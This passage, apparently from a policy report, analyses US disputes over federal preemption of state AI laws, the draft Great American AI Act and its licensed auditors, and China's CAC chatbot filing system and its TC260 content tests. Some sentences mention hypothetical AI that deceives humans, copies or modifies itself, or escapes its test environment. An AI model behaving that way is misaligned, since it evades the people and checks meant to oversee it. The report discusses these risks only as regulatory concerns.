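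Secrecy would also make mistakes harder to find. Even the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian body, tried to keep its failed cooling tests from the congressional committee that supervised it. An intelligence agency can classify such results, which leaves customers, outside scientists and most members of Congress unable to judge whether a model is safe or the agency is competent. Foreign users are also likely to fare worse, since a security service has reason to see their access as a risk. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) pointed out that allied countries lost a tool for defending their own networks when Commerce cut off Mythos.

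### Attempts to override state AI laws

Preemption occurs when federal law overrides state law. It normally requires an Act of Congress, or a rule that an agency issues within the powers Congress has given it.

In May 2025 the House passed Trump's tax and spending bill by a single vote, with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Senators first turned the clause into a condition on broadband funding, then negotiated a five-year version with exceptions. That deal collapsed on 30 June, and the next day the Senate removed the whole clause by 99 votes to 1. The lopsided vote makes the outcome look more certain than it was. Congress arguably came close to enacting the clause, because a compromise had still been possible the day before, although the speed with which support vanished suggests that few senators were committed to the idea.

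On 11 December 2025 Trump tried to get a similar result without Congress. His order told the Justice Department to set up a team to challenge state AI laws in court, and officials to identify states that might lose federal grants because of their laws. *Trump's December 11, 2025 AI Order* compares the order with President Truman's seizure of the steel mills, which the Supreme Court struck down in 1952. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in that case that a president's power is strongest when Congress has agreed and weakest when he acts against its will. By that test Trump's position was weak, since the Senate had refused the same policy five months earlier. But challenging a law in court is much less drastic than seizing a factory, and the Justice Department already has the power to do it. By June 2026 it had joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI against Colorado's law on discrimination by algorithms,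 as Pillsbury notes.

The order also relied on the Federal Trade Commission and the Federal Communications Commission, which have powers of their own. In slides for Vermont's legislature, Sehgal (2026), in *POTUS Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, doubted that either could do much. The FTC polices unfair and deceptive practices, so its authority would conflict with a state AI law only if that law required a company to be unfair or deceptive. The FCC regulates telecommunications, and Congress has never clearly given it authority over AI. That matters because an agency that lacks the power to regulate something will generally struggle to stop the states from regulating it. In 2019, for example, a federal appeals court let the FCC give up most of its control over internet providers but struck down its attempt to forbid states to impose their own rules.

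### What the Great American AI Act would settle

In June 2026, a Republican and a Democrat in the House released a draft statute that is the fullest attempt to replace these improvised arrangements. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) would take the government's testing centre out of NIST, keep it in the Commerce Department and make it something close to a regulator.

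| Subject | Late 2026 | Under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Testing centre's money | $10 million a year from Congress | Up to $100 million a year for three years, plus fees from auditors and large developers |
| Company safety frameworks | Voluntary under federal law | Compulsory for developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations |
| Serious incidents | No federal legal duty to report | Report to the centre within 15 days |
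| Auditors | No licence or agreed qualifications | Need a licence from the centre |
| Penalty | None | Up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts separately |

The draft borrows most of its duties from California's law, including the computing power threshold, but its daily penalty could be much larger. Frameworks would also have to cover risks from models used only inside the company, which would narrow a gap like the one thalidomide exposed in drug law.

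The fees could matter more than the authorised $100 million, which Congress would still have to appropriate each year. The centre could spend the fees without another vote, so a hostile majority could not defund it as easily as Republicans defunded the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. But it would come to depend partly on money from the companies it oversees, as the FDA did after 1992.

The most original part of the draft is a system of licensed private auditors, called independent verification organisations. The centre would set their qualifications and rules on conflicts of interest, read their reports, pass suspected violations to the Attorney General, and suspend or revoke the licences of auditors who broke the rules. This would fill the gap in the Accord that audit firms have complained about. Auditors would also have a reason not to be too lenient, because they could lose their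 licences. Transformer points out, though, that companies would have to use a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations.

Auditors would check whether a company obeys the law and judge whether its safeguards are good enough. The draft defines "good enough" as making a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of certain events that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. Suppose a model's expected benefits are $20 billion and it has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, so the model passes. If the chance is 3%, the expected harm is $30 billion and the model fails. No auditor can yet tell a 1% chance of such a disaster from a 3% chance. The FDA makes a comparable judgement about drugs, but it bases that judgement on randomised trials.

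Two clauses could cause trouble later. One, like a clause in the AI Security and Innovation Act, bans regulating a company on the basis of information it has given the centre. The centre is also supposed to refer audit findings for prosecution, so Congress would need to make clear that the ban does not cover those findings. Under the other clause, the section that creates the centre expires after three years. If Congress did not extend it in time and the companies' duties continued, companies would owe reports to an office that no longer existed. The GAO warned of much the same problem when the Civil Aeronautics Board was closing.

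In exchange for the federal rules, the draft would temporarily override certain state laws regulating the development of AI models. State attorneys general could still choose to receive incident reports and sue companies under the federal law. This was not enough for most Democrats, and Transformer reported in July that the preemption clause had left the draft with almost no chance of passing in that Congress.

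### The case for and against preemption

A developer cannot sensibly train one version of a frontier model for California and another for Texas, so the strictest large state tends to set the rules for the whole country, although people elsewhere have no vote in its elections. Federal officials also have classified intelligence and experienced testers that no state can match. A company dealing with a dangerous incident would do better to send one report to an office that can act on it than to send several reports with different deadlines.

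Supporters also argue that conflicting rules overwhelm small firms. The argument is more convincing for laws on the everyday use of AI, such as Colorado's, than for laws on frontier models. California's and New York's frontier-model laws apply to large developers and already resemble each other closely, so complying with both costs the biggest companies relatively little.

Opponents of federal preemption worry that Congress will remove state AI rules and put little or nothing in their place, as the 2025 moratorium would have done. Airline deregulation shows how this can happen. When Congress deregulated air fares in 1978, it barred the states from regulating airlines' prices, routes and services so that they could not undo the reform. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which had regulated fares, no longer exists, but the bar on the states is still in force. In 1992 the Supreme Court held that it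 stopped state attorneys general from enforcing their own guidelines against misleading fare advertisements.

Preemption would also make an early mistake harder to correct. Legislators can now compare state laws and copy whichever works, but a single federal law would leave them nothing to compare, and Congress is slow to amend its laws even when the faults are plain. Nobody yet knows whether company frameworks reduce danger, which is a reason to keep trying more than one approach.

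Medical device law suggests a compromise. In 1996 the Supreme Court refused to shield a device cleared by the 510(k) route from lawsuits under state law, largely because the FDA had never properly examined whether the device was safe. In 2008 it decided that a device with full FDA approval is protected from many such lawsuits. Applied to AI, this principle would let federal law displace state rules only on questions that a federal body has examined. Licensing an auditor and publishing a framework would not count as examining them, so on this view the draft would justify overriding duplicate paperwork but not stricter state safety rules. Any preemption should also expire no later than the centre does, or the states could remain barred from regulating after the federal overseer had gone.

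### The new Congress

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027, when every unfinished bill will lapse.

| Proposal | What it would settle | Progress in the old Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Federal duties for developers, licensed auditors, preemption | Discussion draft, not introduced by July 2026 |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | A statute for the testing centre | Approved by a House committee in June 2026 |
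| Remote Access Security Act | Whether export law covers remote use | Passed by the House in January 2026 |

The election makes a broad ban on state AI laws much less likely, since most Democrats already considered the narrower clause in the June draft too sweeping. Other federal AI legislation could still fail, because Trump can veto bills until January 2029 and overriding him takes two-thirds of both houses. The most likely deal is similar to the one in the draft, with Democrats accepting limited preemption and Republicans accepting binding duties. Transformer expected that legislators might take up the section on licensed auditors after the elections. The companies that signed the Accord should object less to that section, because they have already agreed to hire auditors.

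Democrats can conduct oversight without the president's signature. Their committee chairs will be able to summon Clayton, Kessler and Lutnick and demand documents about the export letters. Meeks would be well placed to do this if he moves from senior minority member to chairman, as is usual. Hearings could produce the first detailed public record of who decided what in June 2026, which historians would need to judge how many options were really open.

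By Capoccia and Kelemen's definition, the juncture over preemption is still open. Congress could plausibly allow state laws, limit them or replace them, and no earlier decision has made any of these options much harder to choose. The choice of a federal overseer is also open, but officials are adding to the existing arrangement every month. The task force's 120 days run out about six weeks after the new Congress begins. If the task force proposes a bill, Congress will have a real choice between the security services and a civilian centre. If it proposes only more voluntary reporting, the present arrangement could continue by default.

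Divided government makes that outcome more likely because it obstructs new laws, just as it protects existing agencies, according to Lewis's figures. Without an agreement by the end of 2028, export letters, voluntary previews and a presidential task force will have governed frontier AI for two and a half years, and companies will have built their release procedures around these measures.

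## China's internet regulator and its AI registration system

Unlike the United States, China has required companies since 2023 to submit their public chatbots for government review before release. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which reviews them, began as an office for controlling news and discussion on the internet. It reused a registry it had opened in 2022 for the algorithms that decide what people see online, rather than waiting for an AI law.

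### From online content to AI

The State Council, China's cabinet, set up the predecessor of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) in May 2011 to clean up the internet and manage online news. DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China’s Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022) traces the office to the Communist Party's propaganda system. In 2014 it took its present English name and became the secretariat of a party group on cybersecurity that Xi Jinping chaired. According to the Lowy Institute, it initially struggled against better-resourced bodies such as the Ministry of Public Security. Laws passed in 2016 and 2021 extended its work to cybersecurity, data and privacy.

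The regulator's involvement with AI began in 2017, when the Chinese Communist Party turned against ByteDance, whose news apps used an algorithm to choose each user's stories. Sheehan (2023) explains in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* that the party saw this as a threat to its ability to set the public agenda. Rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022. They require companies to uphold "mainstream value orientations", but they also restrict unfair pricing and protect delivery workers whose hours are set by an algorithm. The content regulator took on this small part of labour policy because academics and journalists had publicised the workers' conditions.

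The same rules created the registry. They required a service to file if it had "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities" (DigiChina's translation, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, 2022). The company had ten working days after launch to describe its algorithm and submit a self-assessment. The largest fine for failing to file was 100,000 yuan, around $15,000. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) found no sign that filing gave the government direct access to a company's code.

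In November 2022 the CAC and two ministries issued rules on synthetic media, which used the same registry and required labels on content that might mislead people. ChatGPT was released five days later. The new rules covered most of what it could do, but the CAC had written them with faked videos in mind and considered them inadequate for chatbots. By April 2023 it had drafted separate measures for generative AI. The draft required a chatbot's output to be "true and accurate", which no developer could guarantee. After companies and scholars debated the draft, the final version of July 2023 required only effective measures to improve accuracy.

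Another ministry could have led AI regulation instead of the CAC. The Ministry of Science and Technology had played a large part in China's 2017 AI plan and had set up committees on AI ethics, and the industry ministry had technical experts. Sheehan describes how the CAC got its concerns onto the agenda of the party's Central Committee, wrote the drafts, and then brought in other ministries as co-signatories. Little of what the ministries said to each other is public, so outsiders cannot tell whether another one came close to taking charge.

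### How a company registers a chatbot

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Companies and universities that develop or use AI without offering it to the public are exempt. The measures require services that can influence public opinion to undergo a security assessment and file under the 2022 rules. Read literally, this requirement would still let a company file after launch.

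Officials have applied the measures much more strictly. Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a pseudonymous article based partly on interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024, found that the CAC had added a second and more demanding filing for public generative AI. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, confirm that this "dual filing" still applies. The details have varied between companies and over time, but a typical case runs as follows:

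1. The company files its algorithm with the central CAC, which is largely a formality.
2. It tests the model and sends the CAC's provincial office a security report, its user agreement, its rules for annotating training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
3. It opens test accounts so that officials, or contractors working for them, can question the model before launch.
4. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the company adjusts the model and tries again, sometimes for several rounds.
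5. The authorities publish the successful filing, and the company displays its filing number to users.

An application that merely calls a model someone else has filed needs only a simpler registration with a local office.

Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, has written that many firms merely register their assessments, while Sheehan argues that officials turned registration into something like a licence by withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them. The interviews support Sheehan. A company cannot formally fail, but it can remain stuck in revisions while its rivals launch. The CAC began requiring permission before launch where it had required only notice afterwards, without changing the text the registry is based on. One lawyer told Bit Wise that "practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later."

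The system has grown quickly. Cui (2025) gives early totals from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the totals for the end of 2025, and the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) gives the latest.

| End of | Generative AI services filed | Applications registered locally |
|---|---|---|
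| December 2023 | 64 | |
| December 2024 | 302 | |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The CAC publishes only successful filings, so these figures do not show how strict it is. The Chinese news site 36Kr estimated in May 2024 that about 45% of the country's 305 models had been filed successfully, but 60 of the 305 came from academic institutions that may never have planned to release them publicly.

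### What the tests look for

The tests come from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, which published them as a technical document in February 2024. A revised version became a national standard in November 2025. The standard is formally a recommendation, but TC260 wrote it to support the filing system, so a company that ignores it takes a considerable risk. Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft the standard.

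State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), the text of the standard, lists 31 risks.

| Group | Risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Incitement to subversion, separatism, pornography, harmful false information |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, gender, age or occupation |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, revealing trade secrets |
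| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, breaches of privacy |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or unhelpful medical or financial answers |

A company builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks, draws at least 1,000 of them, and checks the model's answers. At least 90% of the answers must be free of every listed risk. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a sample that it should. The questions it should answer include some about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". A model that refuses to discuss politics at all therefore can't pass, so companies have to train their models to give acceptable answers.

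A 90% pass mark makes some sense for content control, which aims to keep the total amount of forbidden material low, but it would be a poor standard for dangerous capabilities. If a model gave usable instructions for making a weapon one time in ten, and each attempt were independent, someone who asked 20 times would have about an 88% chance of getting them at least once.

TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) told companies to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to its possible use in writing malware or creating biological or chemical weapons. But the clause had no test or pass mark, and the 2025 standard has no equivalent clause. That standard requires checks for hidden backdoors and hostile inputs, which protect the model from attackers but do not measure what the model itself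 could do.

### What the registry made easy

Reusing the registry saved the CAC a lot of time. It published the generative AI draft in April 2023 and had binding measures in force by 15 August, whereas the EU's AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to law. Officials also learned from running the registry. In early meetings about it, they reportedly showed so little technical understanding that company staff had to use metaphors, but they have since handled several years of filings.

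The registry has since expanded to new kinds of products. The 133 services that completed filing in September and October 2026 included three that run on mobile phones and one that imitates human companionship. Sheehan had noted that the 2022 synthetic-media rules did not cover services that work offline, but the 2025 standard has a section on models installed on a device.

Each filing also makes the system more useful to others, since hundreds of applications rely on models the CAC has already accepted. This resembles the 510(k) route for medical devices, except that officials have usually tested the model at the start of the chain. Like the 510(k) route, the 2023 measures were supposed to be temporary. They are still called "interim", and the CAC still cites them as its authority.

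Because China's registration system started with public services, a company can train a very capable model and use it internally without filing. The measures exempt AI that the public cannot use. If such a model escaped its test environment or helped an employee attack another network, other Chinese laws might apply, but officials would have had no warning from the registry.

### Additions since 2024

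Later measures have dealt with some of these gaps, though not all of them run through the registry.

| Addition | Main body responsible | Link to the registry |
|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks, September 2024 and September 2025 | TC260 | None; they are guidance |
| AI safety association, February 2025 | Chinese research institutions | None |
| Labelling rules, September 2025 | CAC, with other agencies | Direct |
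| Cybersecurity Law amendment, January 2026 | National legislature | Indirect, through the CAC's role under that law |
| Draft export controls, October 2026 | Ministry of Commerce | None |

The labelling rules are the clearest case of layering. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, they require visible labels on AI-generated content and hidden ones in the file's data, and a mandatory national standard sets the formats. The consultancy Asia Growth Partners points out that the rules also refer to the 2022 filing duty. The standard for registering a chatbot includes a check on its labels.

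The two safety frameworks come closer to the concerns of Western AI safety institutes. Both discuss the misuse of AI for weapons and the possibility of losing control of it, and the second gives loss of control more prominence. The first version, in the English text of SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2025), proposes measures for groups ranging from research institutions to users and industry associations, but no company has to pass a test based on it before release.

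The China AI Safety and Development Association, which appeared around the time of the Paris summit, brings together existing universities and institutes. It gives foreign governments and researchers a Chinese counterpart, but it can't demand access to a model or delay a launch. The amendment to the Cybersecurity Law has more legal weight. It commits the state to improving how it monitors and assesses AI risks and to supporting AI research, but it does not create a new regulator or say which dangers officials must test for. The CAC already coordinates work under that law, so it is well placed to claim any new tasks.

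Only the export proposal gives another ministry a say over models themselves. On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying a restricted model overseas but not foreigners' use of it through a website, app or programming interface. In June the US Commerce Department had treated such remote use as an export. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and the ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

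The commerce ministry is a second centre of authority but does not yet rival the CAC. It would decide which models may leave the country, while the CAC decides which ones the Chinese public may use. A company could need both approvals for the same model without either body examining whether it might escape human control. The balance could change if the ministry hires experts to judge which models are powerful enough to restrict, because they would have skills that the CAC's question banks do not require. Sheehan predicted in 2023 that the CAC's lead might weaken as regulation moved beyond online content. So far the CAC has kept its lead in domestic regulation but has not extended it to exports.

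### Party priorities or inertia

The registry's survival may have little to do with path dependence. The party wants to control information, the CAC exists to do that, and the registry is a convenient tool for it. On this view, content tests would have come first whichever ministry had led, and they will continue as long as the leadership cares about them. The CAC's ties to the party support this argument. Since 2018 it has been listed under the party's Central Committee, outside the ordinary State Council structure, and in 2022 its director was also a deputy head of the party's propaganda department. CLAWS's *Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC)* (2026), from an Indian defence think tank, concludes that the agency puts party authority ahead of administrative autonomy.

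Party leaders could also replace the registry far more easily than an American president could replace the FDA's approval process. They reorganised much of the government with a single plan in 2018, and no independent legislature or court can block them. Companies and provincial offices have invested in the filing procedure, but they could do little to defend it if party leaders ordered a change.

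Party priorities explain less about the form of the rules. Sheehan found no sign that Xi had directed the details of AI regulation, and he traces many provisions to scholars and think tanks working within limits the party set. The protections for delivery workers had nothing to do with propaganda but still ended up in the CAC's rules, apparently because officials used a rulemaking process already under way. Beijing did not try to fit the export proposal into the registry, however, and gave that task to the ministry that already handled exports.

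The best evidence would come from a change in the leadership's priorities. If Xi made loss of control a priority and the filing tests still covered mainly political and social content several years later, inertia would be the better explanation. If the tests changed within months, or another ministry took them over, the registry had only been a tool of the leadership. There was a hint of inertia in 2025, when TC260's guidance gave loss of control more attention but its standard for filings omitted the earlier warning about it. However, the leadership may have been content to leave that danger to voluntary guidance.

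Data on budgets and staffing would help separate the explanations by showing how much the state has invested in the registry and whether officials have resisted moving those resources elsewhere. DigiChina noted in 2022 that the CAC published neither its budget nor its internal structure. Records of companies whose applications failed would be even more useful. They could show whether officials had ever held back a politically harmless model because it was too capable at hacking or biology, which would mean the registry already does more than its published tests suggest.
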